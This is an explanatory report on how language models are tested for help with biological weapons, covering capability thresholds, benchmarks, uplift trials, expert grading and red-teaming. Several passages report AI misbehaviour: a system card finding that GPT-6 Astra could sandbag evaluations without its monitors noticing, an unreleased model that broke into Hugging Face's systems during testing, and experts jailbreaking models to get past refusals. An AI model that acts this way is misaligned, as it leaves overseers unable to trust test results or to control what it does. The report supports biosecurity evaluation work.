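# Testing language models for help with biological weapons: what the tests require and why they are costly

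## What the tests try to find out

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, test their most capable new models to learn whether these could help somebody make a biological weapon. Outside groups such as SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, run tests too. Such testing dates back to at least 2023. The results matter because OpenAI and Anthropic have both adopted safety policies that call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of ability.

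Language models learn biology even though developers do not usually specialise them for it, because their training text includes scientific papers, books and online discussions. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives a second reason for concern, which is that a good enough model can help someone who gets stuck halfway through an unfamiliar procedure, while a website cannot. Anthropic still considers an AI-assisted attack a low-probability, high-impact event. The tests are meant to show how much a given model changes that probability.

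### Uplift is a comparison

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have, usually the internet. A model that recites a textbook chapter gives no uplift to someone who can borrow the textbook. Researchers measure uplift directly with an uplift trial, in which all participants attempt the same tasks but only some have the model.

Uplift compares how often people succeed with and without a model, so a multiple means little without the unaided success rate. Suppose a model makes people five times as likely to complete a difficult task. If one in 1,000 would have succeeded unaided, five now do, and nearly everyone still fails. If 15 in 100 would have succeeded, 75 now do, so most people can complete a task that few could before. If 25 in 100 would have succeeded, a fivefold gain is impossible. Even if all 100 succeeded with the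 model, the uplift would be only fourfold, which is below the threshold of a company that had decided to worry at fivefold.

The unaided success rate also limits what a trial can detect. If one person in 1,000 succeeds without the model and five in 1,000 succeed with it, a trial with 100 people in each group has a better than even chance of producing no successes in either group.

Developers also have to choose what to compare the model with. Anthropic's own trials use the internet. For its most important biological threshold, OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and for one of its thresholds, Anthropic uses a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed date in the past helps developers notice gradual change. If they compared each model only with the one before, many small increases in capability could add up to a large one without any of them looking serious. But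 it is hard to give a control group the internet as it was in 2021.

### Novices, experts and capability thresholds

Testers want to know whether a model could help two kinds of user. One is a novice with some basic scientific training who tries to make a threat that specialists already know how to make. The other is an expert who attempts something new. The novice lacks knowledge that specialists already have, so testers can write questions with known answers and check whether the model gets them right. They can't do this for the expert, who needs help with problems that nobody has solved.

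Each company turns these two cases into capability thresholds, levels of ability at which its policy requires stronger safeguards. The wording below comes from the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026. Both companies' thresholds also cover chemical weapons, but OpenAI prioritizes biological tests because the potential harm is greater, and uses them as its indicator for both kinds of weapon.

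| Threshold | Who gets the help | What they could then do | Stated point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "Novice" actors: anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody at all if the model can run the whole process through connected equipment | Develop a highly dangerous new threat; without human help, produce a new or already regulated one | None |
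| Anthropic, lower (non-novel weapons) | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | Create or obtain, and deploy, weapons with serious potential for catastrophe | None |
| Anthropic, higher (novel weapons) | A well-resourced team | Do work that would otherwise require recruiting a world-leading specialist | The best AI models of 2023 |

The footnotes to Anthropic's higher threshold add details that are not in the table. The team might have millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates from leading programmes. The specialists the model would replace may number in the hundreds worldwide. The weapons could cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

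When a model crosses a threshold, the company must act. At its High threshold, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases the model. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, and it commits to halting further development until it has specified them. At its lower threshold, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as those it already uses, which include automated filters on what users ask and what the model answers. At its higher threshold, it would extend those protections to more kinds of use.

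None of these definitions contains a number. OpenAI's High threshold depends on whether a model gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance", meaning help that improves on what the person could have done without it. Anthropic's lower threshold depends on whether a model can "significantly help". How much is meaningful or significant remains a judgement, and two careful people could disagree about the same scores. Anthropic concedes that it cannot specify in advance which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group weighs the test results with everything else it knows and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides.

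The definitions also change. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. Its current policy refers to a well-resourced team instead, and Anthropic (2026) lists a May 2026 revision of the novel-weapons threshold, made "to better track the threat model of concern". OpenAI's wording may change too. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its framework for cybersecurity reasons. One upcoming model seemed close to the Critical level for hacking, and another, unreleased, had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI was still using the High and Critical labels when it released GPT-6.2 in November.

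### The families of test

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are leading AI developers, sorts biological evaluations into three methods. Two test the model itself, and the third tests what people can do with it. Two of the three methods come in two forms each, so in practice there are five families of test.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, scored the same way for every model. Software usually does the scoring, which makes benchmarks cheap to repeat and easy to compare across models. The Forum also counts automated agent tasks as benchmarks, but they are different enough to treat separately, because the model gets tools and has to carry out a piece of work. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the larger of the two GPT-6.2 models, the firm Sequitur Research set up a simulated laboratory project on harmless organisms that would have taken several weeks of real bench work.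 The model had to design the experiment, operate the instruments and recover from its mistakes without further guidance.

In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model in open-ended conversation to find dangerous help it could give. They can follow up a suspicious answer and find risks that no question-writer thought of. But the results depend heavily on who does the testing, so it is hard to compare two models tested by different people.

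The Forum's third method is the controlled study, which includes uplift trials. Most of these are randomised controlled trials, in which researchers assign participants to groups by chance so that they can attribute a difference in results to the model. In a trial on paper, participants do only desk work. Anthropic's version gave them up to two days to write a plan, which biodefence experts graded. A trial in a wet lab, a laboratory where people handle real biological materials, more closely resembles making a weapon. It is the only one of the five that can show how much depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words, such as judging by eye when a reaction is ready.

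Only the controlled studies measure uplift as defined above. A benchmark score describes the model alone, so estimating what a person could achieve with the model requires a further inference, often a large one, and larger still if the questions cover general biology. For that reason the Forum also classifies tests by subject, separating general scientific knowledge and reasoning from hazardous knowledge and from the automation of laboratory work. Benchmarks were nevertheless the most common method in the early years. Of the 18 public documents from 2023 and 2024 that the Forum lists, 12 report benchmarks, six report red-teaming and six report a controlled study (some report two methods).

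### Why failing a test tells more than passing one

Benchmarks were popular partly because they were cheap, but their logic was also sound. To guide a novice through making a weapon, a model would have to be able to answer certain technical questions, among many other things. If it cannot answer them even when its testers have done everything they can to help it, it cannot guide the novice, and the developer can stop there, having spent little more than computing time. This is a rule-out, a conclusion that the model is too weak to pose the risk, based on its failure on an easier test.

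Success on the same test does not support an equally firm conclusion, because the model has cleared only one of many hurdles. A novice might still not know what to ask, be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one, lack the manual skill for the work, or be unable to get the materials.

OpenAI has built this asymmetry into its procedure. Every model covered by the framework first goes through automated tests that the company calls scalable evaluations, with a score fixed in advance as a warning level. If the model stays below that level, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it has not reached High and recommend nothing further. If the model scores above it, the group can declare the threshold crossed or ask for a "deep dive", which may mean expert red-teaming or a wet-lab study. OpenAI says it releases models too often to run the slow tests every time, so it runs them periodically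 to check that the quick ones still work.

A finding that a model lacks a dangerous ability is only as reliable as the elicitation behind it, meaning the work of getting the model to show its full ability. A model that refuses to answer may still know the answer. OpenAI therefore tests a version that almost never refuses, at the highest settings and with the best supporting software available. It treats each round's result as a lower bound on what misusers might get from the model later.

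A newer difficulty is that a model might do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, states that Astra could strategically underperform in evaluations without its monitors noticing. OpenAI found this in tests where it deliberately pushed the model to evade detection, so the result is not evidence that Astra has sandbagged a biology test of its own accord. Still, concluding that a model lacks an ability because it failed a test requires more support than it did for weaker models.

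### How cheap clearance ended

Until early 2025 the quick route generally worked. In April of that year OpenAI could still write that its most advanced models, even without safeguards, were not capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology. But the models were only slightly below that level, and *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* announced that OpenAI expected upcoming models to reach High.

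By July, OpenAI was treating *ChatGPT agent*, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, as High in biology, although its system card said the company had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice. OpenAI soon did the same with *GPT-5*. Anthropic had already added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a similar precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with basic scientific training.

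The models had improved relative to human experts. SecureBio's virology test covers the kind of problems that come up when laboratory work goes wrong. Anthropic reported that, within a year, Claude went from scoring below world-class experts on this test to scoring comfortably above them, even though the experts were answering questions in their own specialities. The company saw the same change on multiple benchmarks, especially in molecular biology. When every new model scores high on a question set, developers can no longer use it to rule out dangerous capabilities in any of them.

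With these scores, developers could no longer use a cheap test to show that the models were safe, although the scores did not show that the models were dangerous either. A developer could assume that its model could give novices dangerous help and apply the safeguards, as both companies did. That settled what the company should do but left open whether the assumption was true. To find out, a developer had to pay for a study of real people working with the model.

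The factual question is still open for experts and novel threats, because neither company has declared that threshold crossed. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models High for biology and chemistry, one level below Critical. SecureBio, an outside tester, likewise reported in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that the model was highly capable, with mixed changes from its predecessors and no distinct jump. But OpenAI has begun to prepare for Critical, and convened 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists for two days to help decide which bottlenecks to watch and how to test for them.

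The resulting tests depend on scarce experts and unpublished data. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of several. The company collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics to test whether the model could predict the outcomes of real experiments. It has no agreed score that would count as worrying for the simulated laboratory project, so neither a pass nor a fail is strong evidence of how dangerous the model is. It also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to try to get new and dangerous ideas from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. They judged the model weak at producing such ideas.

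That verdict is a rule-out like the earlier ones, but it required two of the world's leading specialists and a secure facility. It is also narrower than it looks, because the experts were told to use minimal, open-ended prompts to imitate an adversary without specialised knowledge. The Critical threshold mainly concerns people who have that knowledge and would press the model much harder.

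## Writing question sets that general benchmarks cannot replace

A developer could use existing biology benchmarks before paying specialists to write new questions. Many are public, and software can score them, but most measure whether a model would make a good research assistant. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review for the research group Epoch AI, covered the biological tests of eight AI companies. LAB-Bench, a general test of laboratory biology, was one of the three question sets that appeared most often. In one part of it, models have to spot errors deliberately added to public protocols. Ho and Berg doubted that this reveals much about weapons risk, since an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

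A general benchmark also tends to produce a single average, which can be falsely reassuring. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that fails three-quarters of the questions but correctly answers the quarter that together explain one weapons-related task. They add that earlier question sets did not distinguish a state programme from a small group of extremists, and left out the non-biological parts of an attack.

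Four purpose-built question sets show what it takes to improve on general benchmarks. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. SecureBio wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, and a team at the firms Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group wrote the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark. The fourth, Bio-Probe, is an internal OpenAI test built on unpublished experiments, and it appears in the company's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

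| Question set | Size | Form of answer | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP (2024) | 4,157 questions, 1,273 of them on biosecurity | One choice out of four | Anyone |
| Virology Capabilities Test (2025) | 322 questions with images | All the correct statements from a list | Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers in the field |
| Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark (2025) | 1,010 prompts | Free text, graded by specialists | Vetted users only, for the task list behind the prompts |
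| Bio-Probe (2026) | 21 experimental results | A probability | OpenAI, which uses it internally |

### From threat model to finished question

Writing a custom question set starts with a threat model, which describes who might attack and what they would have to do. For WMDP, academics and technical consultants drew up threat models for each of the three fields, then wrote questions that an attacker might face.

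The bacterial team documented this stage in much more detail. They drafted an outline of how an attack might unfold and asked ten specialists to correct it. These specialists had worked at places such as the FBI's weapons-of-mass-destruction directorate, the White House science office and several universities. The corrected outline had nine categories, divided into 27 elements. The same ten people then listed the tasks in each element, leaving out whatever applied equally to other kinds of terrorism and looking for requirements that would stay the same for at least five years. They listed 117 tasks before anyone wrote a question.

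Even so, the outline is informed guesswork. Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge that, as far as they know, no benchmark writer has planned or carried out a biological attack, so the writers have to reason from past cases. A determined attacker may think of a route they missed.

The team recruited seven specialists and eight people with little or no technical background in biology, many of them graduate students, to write the questions. It wanted both groups because novices and experts ask different questions. At least three people worked on every task, and five on the tasks where the specialists expected AI to help most. They wrote 2,991 questions, which the researchers cut to 1,361 by merging duplicates and dropping questions that were unintelligible, concerned terrorism in general or were easy to answer without AI.

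These were still only things that an attacker might want to know, and a tester needs exact prompts to give a model. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team collected more than 7,000 candidate prompts through web-based prompt writing, red-teaming and a search of existing benchmarks, and kept about one in seven. After removing duplicates, the team checked how far an ordinary web search would get with each prompt. They kept a prompt if the answer seemed to be missing from the web, if searching gave a wrong answer, or if a full answer would have required a long search or further analysis.

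This filter builds the comparison with the internet into the questions, so a good answer from the model is at least some evidence of uplift. The questions can also go out of date, because a new web page can make a prompt useless for this purpose.

Newer sets have needed teams of similar size. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the 542 prompts of *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous requests and still answer legitimate ones. Every prompt went through three rounds of expert review, and the team kept only those approved by consensus, then wrote more to fill gaps in coverage. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), which has a similar purpose, took 14 specialists.

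### Removing what is too dangerous to publish

Specialists have to check questions for danger as well as accuracy, because publishing true information can create a risk, known as an information hazard. At least two experts from different organisations checked the quality of each WMDP question, and the team immediately dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive. Two further specialists then judged every question in biology and chemistry, where most of the concerns lay. That step alone required more than 3,300 judgements on the questions that survived. Outside lawyers also helped the team check the set against US export-control rules. The set cost over $200,000 to develop.

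Li and colleagues also deliberately asked about knowledge that leads up to hazardous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms a component of it, rather than about the hazardous knowledge itself. They reasoned that a model that knows this related material probably has the hazardous knowledge too, and that a model must know the related material to have the hazardous knowledge.

The researchers tested whether harmless questions can stand in for harmful ones by using a private set of 122 biosecurity questions that reviewers had removed as too sensitive, about one for every ten that stayed. Two open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones. When the researchers used further training to remove hazardous knowledge from the models, both scores fell together. These results are decent evidence that the substitution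 works. But both sets are multiple-choice, so the results don't show much about whether either model could guide a person through a long piece of work.

Many benchmarks avoid the organisms historically linked to weapons programmes and ask about safer ones instead. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* that the public record on the two groups differs in kind, so models may have learned different things about them, and nobody can assume that a model is weaker on the dangerous group. Their bacterial benchmark therefore allows the real organisms in its prompts but leaves out the answers, so anyone who obtained the file would have only the questions.

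That reduces the hazard but doesn't remove it, because the ordered list of 117 tasks could itself serve as a blueprint for an attack. The team therefore restricts the list to vetted users. In *Latest from the FMF*, the Frontier Model Forum announced that the benchmark was complete but that the dataset and the papers about it would have to wait for an information-hazard review. The papers came out in December 2025.

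### Deciding what counts as a right answer

Multiple-choice questions are easy to score, but their format can hide differences in ability between models. OpenAI ran an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test on two of its models, o1 and o3, and had them pick a single correct answer to each question. Both scored 59 per cent. When SecureBio later used its recommended format, in which the model must identify every correct answer and no others, o1 scored 35 per cent and o3 scored 44. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) suggest in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that the easier format may have reached its ceiling. The two versions also had slightly different questions, so the format may not explain all of the difference.

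Free-text answers are closer to what a real user would get, but people have to grade them. In the pilot of the bacterial benchmark, the team tested an open-source model that they declined to name because it refused so few prompts. It refused about 8 per cent, although the team was deliberately trying to get past its refusals. Fifteen specialists graded the 942 usable answers. Each specialist received between 200 and 400 answers and scored every one on five scales, including accuracy, completeness and danger to the public. Testing one model therefore took between 3,000 and 6,000 readings. Three of the graders started on a prototype tool that skipped some of the questions, and all three later switched to the older tool.

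The answers averaged 7.3 out of 10 for accuracy but only 4.8 for completeness. About 10 per cent reached the lower of two warning levels on accuracy, completeness and danger together, and 1 per cent reached the higher. The team concluded that the model posed a relatively low risk. However, the paper's figures are inconsistent on a looser measure, which counts an answer if it is either dangerous or both accurate and complete. The paper reports 48 per cent overall at the lower level, but its breakdown of the same measure shows at least 75 per cent in each of the nine categories.

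Ackerman and colleagues say this kind of grading takes far fewer resources than red-teaming. The grading is still slow for a benchmark. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biological tasks for AI agents, lists fast scoring among its design principles because new models arrive so quickly.

OpenAI used one of its own models to mark free-text answers, so that people did not have to read each one. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company designed the long-form questions and detailed marking rules with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous agents in national-security work. A biosecurity expert checked whether the marks were sensible, and OpenAI adjusted the rules and the automatic marker in response. This approach moves the specialist labour to the start, after which each new run costs little. Its weakness is that confidence in the marker depends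 largely on its agreement with one person.

### Who can check a secret test

The more closely a question resembles real weapons work, the more a tester can learn from it, and the more an attacker might too, so the fewest people are allowed to see the most realistic questions. This restriction makes flaws harder to catch, because outsiders are the most likely to notice a wrong answer key or a question that has little to do with the threat.

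WMDP is public, so Ho and Berg could read its questions, and they objected that many resemble a science quiz. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 with a private set of 33 questions on bioweapons knowledge, and outsiders cannot tell whether that set is a much better test than WMDP or a worse one. According to Reed and colleagues, Anthropic's description leaves unclear whether the set tests the recall of facts or the ability to reason and plan.

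SecureBio compromised on access to the Virology Capabilities Test by publishing a full account of how it works while limiting who could have the dataset. SecureBio wrote the questions, which come with original photographs and microscope images, so that nobody could find the answers online. Expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1 per cent on questions in their own sub-fields. Because the account was public, Ho and Berg could assess the test. They considered it substantially more informative than WMDP or LAB-Bench because it covers practical know-how that matters for work with viruses.

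Ho and Berg accept that companies must keep some details secret, but object that they also leave out harmless ones. For example, in its trial on planning how to acquire a bioweapon, Anthropic set the threshold for serious concern at five times the score of people who had only the internet. Those people scored 25 per cent, which put the threshold at 125 per cent, so no group could reach it unless scores could go above 100. Anthropic did not publish the range of possible scores, and it is hard to see how doing so would have helped an attacker. Ho and Berg also note that companies have a motive to test or report too little, since a worrying result brings restrictions on their product. They conclude that for most tests that are not public benchmarks, readers can do little more than trust the company.

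Two months later, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that addresses much of this. They consulted 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies, and settled on 28 criteria for what a developer should disclose about each chemical or biological benchmark. For instance, a developer should state which threat the test is about, how many questions it has, who checked the marking rules and what score would rule out a dangerous ability. It should also publish at least one sample question and answer, with the sensitive parts blacked out. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish that body's statement instead.

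Reed and colleagues, all three of whom had helped to write the standard, then applied it to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports came out before the standard, so the companies could not have followed it. Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report. No report contained a sample question, a full account of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or a concrete statement of what result would prove the company's conclusion wrong.

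None of those omissions was necessary for security, since developers can redact a sample question and disclosing the last item would reveal nothing about biology. STREAM therefore deals well with careless or convenient omissions, but it does less about the underlying conflict. McCaslin and colleagues state that a report can meet the standard even if its tests are badly flawed, as long as readers have enough information to see the flaws. If the flaw is in the secret questions, readers have to rely on the independent body, which is better than relying on the company but much weaker than open scrutiny.

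### Leakage and the value of unpublished results

Secrecy also protects the test. If a question and its answer end up in a model's training text, the model may repeat the answer without being able to work it out. This is called leakage, or contamination, and in a safety test it makes a model look more dangerous than it is. The developer then loses a quick way to show that a weak model is not dangerous. Leakage also makes it harder to compare models that have seen the questions with models that have not.

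Public question sets can end up in a model's training data as soon as they are published. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) reports that when Nemesys Insights chose 120 prompts to test an Amazon model, it excluded any question that appeared word for word in WMDP. The model may still have learned the same facts from a paraphrase. The bacterial benchmark has some protection because it has no answer key to leak. But even if a question stays secret, its answer may be in the scientific literature, which models are trained on in bulk.

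Bio-Probe avoids that problem by using answers that were not in the literature. Seven academics supplied its 21 results from experiments they had run in 2025 or 2026. In the description that Turner quotes, the model receives the background to an experiment and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. Because the model cannot remember the result or find it online, it has to predict it, which is much closer to what an expert attempting something new would want from it than answering any question with a published answer.

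Such data are scarce, and money only partly solves the problem. Someone has to run a real experiment before there is an answer to test against. Scientists usually want to publish their findings, and published results can enter the next model's training text. OpenAI has to reach them after the experiment but before publication, and persuade them to share work that a competitor would like to see. Seven people provided an average of three results each, and each result will be usable for only a limited time.

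With so few items, luck greatly affects the score. If each result supplied one yes-or-no question, someone tossing a coin would get at least 14 of the 21 right about 9 per cent of the time. Asking for probabilities gives more information per item than asking for a yes or no, but 21 results is still a small sample. OpenAI calls the test exploratory, which seems right.

### Saturation and replacement

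Even if its questions never leak, a benchmark can become saturated as models improve, meaning that they score too high for it to distinguish between them or rule out danger. WMDP left limited room for higher scores from the start. In 2024 Li and colleagues reported that the two open-weight models in their experiments, with 7 billion and 34 billion parameters, scored 66 and 76 per cent on its biology questions, where guessing gives 25. By June 2025 Ho and Berg judged both WMDP and LAB-Bench largely saturated. Of the three sets that companies used most, only the virology test was not, although models were already scoring above expert virologists on it.

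The questions in a benchmark don't all saturate at once. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a 2026 study for the research organisation RAND, Ellison, Lee and colleagues used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. They found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, but that a harder group still distinguishes models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, bear on real-world risk. This suggests that testers could retire questions one by one and keep the hard ones. It is also a reason not to dismiss new scores on old benchmarks, since a small rise in the average may come entirely from the questions that matter most.

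Sometimes testers have to write a new question set. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) replaced LAB-Bench less than two years after it appeared, because models had come close to perfect scores, or passed human scores, on parts of it. The old set had also made allowances for weaker models by using multiple-choice questions and supplying the figure or DNA sequence needed. In the new version, most answers are free text, and in many tasks the model must first find the right paper, file or database entry. Contracted specialists with doctorates, or working towards them, wrote most of the questions on scientific literature, and both they and in-house experts reviewed these several times. Some specialists contributed their own unpublished protocols.

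The official count is 1,912 tasks, but not every task had to be written separately. Staff generated 400 from 20 templates, and another 603 came from asking 201 questions about figures and tables in three ways each. Templates work when software can calculate or verify the answer, as it can for many problems about DNA sequences. The bacterial team could not use them because nobody can calculate whether a piece of advice would help a terrorist.

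Models scored between 26 and 46 percentage points lower on LABBench2 than on the corresponding parts of its predecessor. Much of that drop comes from requiring models to find the material themselves. They read figures well when given the image, but did worse when they had to find the paper first. Scores may therefore rise quickly as models get better at searching. The companies behind the tested models, which include Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, have also since released better ones. Because the whole dataset is public, there is again a risk that the questions will leak into training data. Like its predecessor, LABBench2 tests useful research skills, and it has the same limits as a measure of danger.

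Old question sets rarely fall out of use completely. *BioVeil MATRIX* (May 2026) criticised the bacterial framework for lacking a scale of escalating risk, but used WMDP for its own comparisons, calling it "the most standard point of reference". OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (October 2026) still lists an open-ended version of LAB-Bench's protocol questions alongside a multiple-answer virology test. Reusing questions lets a developer compare a new model with earlier ones, and an unexpectedly low score would still be worth investigating.

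Testers can also use questions that models are able to answer to check whether the models refuse them. When SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra, it considered its most important finding to be about refusals, not ability. An early variant, running without the separate filters that normally surround the model, rarely refused one set of requests that it should have turned down. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused them all.

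## Outside experts as yardsticks, graders and red-teamers

Developers need specialists again after the questions are written. Some specialists take the test so that the developer can compare the model's score with a human one. Others grade plans and long answers that software can't check. Red-teamers question the model freely and report which dangerous answers they got and how much these would help an attacker.

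### The expert baseline

An expert baseline is the score of qualified people on the same test as the model. To collect one for *ABC-Bench*, described in a June 2026 paper, a team mostly from SecureBio recruited biologists with a doctorate in molecular biology, computational biology or a similar field, or equivalent experience in industry. Recruits also needed at least a year of practical molecular biology and, because the tasks were set up as coding problems, two years of programming in Python. The team checked their CVs.

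The team scored 34 submissions across three tasks and excluded two more as incomplete. Participants had up to five hours for each task and earned $200 for each one they finished. The 34 scored submissions cost $6,800 in pay, or $7,200 if the team also paid for the two incomplete ones. These totals don't include recruitment, checking or scoring. Participants spent 175 hours in total, so they earned about $40 an hour. To keep AI help out of the baseline, the team banned assistants, collected screenshots through the freelance marketplace Upwork and compared the submissions with answers written by models.

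The averages are uncertain because the samples are small. The last column below gives an approximate 95 per cent interval, calculated from the published standard errors. It shows roughly how much the average might have differed if the team had recruited other people with the same qualifications.

| Scored submissions | Mean expert score | Standard error | Approximate 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
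| 12 | 33% | 12 points | 7% to 59% |
| 13 | 22% | 7 points | 7% to 37% |
| 9 | 20% | 9 points | 0% to 41% |

On the task with 12 submissions, the average may not be close to any expert's score. The published figures fit a group in which seven experts scored zero, four scored 75 per cent and one scored 100 per cent. That would explain why a model that scored 75 per cent ranked at the 58th percentile of the experts while another, with 76 per cent, ranked at the 92nd. The extra point would have put the second model ahead of the four experts who scored 75 per cent.

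All eight models beat the median expert on every task they didn't refuse. But the conditions may have held the experts back. Several experts made programming errors, and on two tasks a biologist would normally use dedicated design software or work by hand. The team also suspects that early feedback would have helped the experts use their time better on later tasks. A baseline that is too low makes a model look more dangerous than it is. The paper adds that there is no consensus on who counts as an expert, and that other kinds of expert would score differently.

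Even a well-made human baseline stops being useful once models outscore everyone in it. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers an OpenAI model that outscored every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge benchmarks. The model scored 68 per cent on one that tests niche biology known to only a handful of specialists in the world. Setting a higher baseline would require even rarer experts.

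### Marking answers that have no key

A written plan has no answer key, because two sound plans can differ at every step. A single error can also ruin a plan that otherwise reads well, and it usually takes someone who knows the field to notice it. *ABC-Bench* describes grading by people or models as subjective and favors checking a model's output with software, but not every task produces a result that software can check.

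Graders of free text usually work from a rubric, which tells them what to look for and what each score means. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a RAND study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), describes its grading in unusual detail. Teams of researchers played attackers and wrote plans, some with a language model and some without. Eight specialists graded the plans from 1 (catastrophic flaws) to 9 (flawless). Four judged whether the biology was feasible, and four with a background in security judged the rest of the operation.

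The researchers then combined the two scores by taking the square root of their product, so that a high score on one half could not fully make up for a very low score on the other. For example, a plan that scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations received a combined score of 2.37, whereas an ordinary average would have been 2.88.

A rubric reduces disagreement between graders but doesn't eliminate it. On RAND's scale, a plan scoring 6 has only minor flaws and needs minimal adjustment, while a plan scoring 7 has no significant flaws but needs moderate adaptation. A careful grader could give the same plan either score, and the higher score seems to imply more repair work.

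RAND used the Delphi method, a structured way of pooling expert opinion, to deal with disagreement among the graders. The graders first scored the plans on their own and then met for two days. For each plan, the grader who had given the lowest score explained their reasoning first, then the grader who had given the highest, and the others added any new points. Everyone then submitted a final score.

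Scores fell by more than half a point on average when graders settled their differences. The harsher graders may have pointed out real flaws that others had missed, but it may also have mattered that the harshest grader always spoke first. The drop was more than twice the difference the study found between plans written with and without a model. This need not have biased the main comparison, because all the plans in it went through the same process, but the drop shows how much a score can depend on the way graders settle their differences.

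Discussion on this scale was practical because the meeting covered only 14 plans. If the graders in the bacterial benchmark's pilot had discussed each of its 942 answers for ten minutes, they would have needed almost four working weeks together.

### How red-teaming sessions work

Red-teaming a model also takes time, partly because the experts have to learn how to use it. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) reports that leading biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours over six months testing the company's model. Anthropic advised others to plan for at least 100 hours in each subject.

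The experts and Anthropic first worked out which information would be dangerous, how someone would have to combine it to cause harm, and how accurate and frequent the model's answers would have to be. The experts then practised talking to the model and jailbreaking it, which means finding prompts that get round its refusals. They used a secure interface without the monitoring that Anthropic applied to its public product.

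They found that the model sometimes gave accurate and detailed information at an expert level. This was infrequent in most areas, but not all. Larger models did better. Anthropic judged the effect on a would-be attacker to be small but growing fast, and warned that the risk could become real within two to three years. It introduced precautionary safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, just under two years later.

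Anthropic also used the sessions to turn some of the experts' knowledge into quantitative tests that it could run again without them. It found that automatic filters and changes in training both reduced harmful answers. It kept the detailed findings secret.

Gryphon Scientific, the biosecurity firm that later helped OpenAI with its marking rules, red-teamed for Anthropic in the same year. Its staff had advanced degrees in virology or microbiology and decades of experience in biosecurity. *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (Casagrande, 2023), given to a US Senate forum, says the staff wrote several dozen questions and asked each at least ten times, because a model's answers to the same question can vary. The model answered almost all of them accurately at least sometimes, and some critical ones nearly always.

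"At least sometimes" is a low bar, because a model that is right one time in five has an 89 per cent chance of giving at least one correct answer in ten attempts. An expert will recognise a correct answer, but a novice may be unable to tell it from the wrong ones. Gryphon's work on older models is more informative. With developers' help, Gryphon tested versions that simulated models from several months or a year earlier, asking more than a dozen questions 10,000 times. The older versions were significantly worse, which suggested that errors would become rarer.

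A session's findings also depend on which expert runs it. One member of Gryphon's team tested the model on their own postdoctoral research topic and judged its troubleshooting to be at postdoctoral level. Someone from another field could not have made that judgement. Experts can also reach different conclusions about the same model. They did so when red-teaming Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic called the results mixed in *Strategic warning for AI risk* (March 2025).

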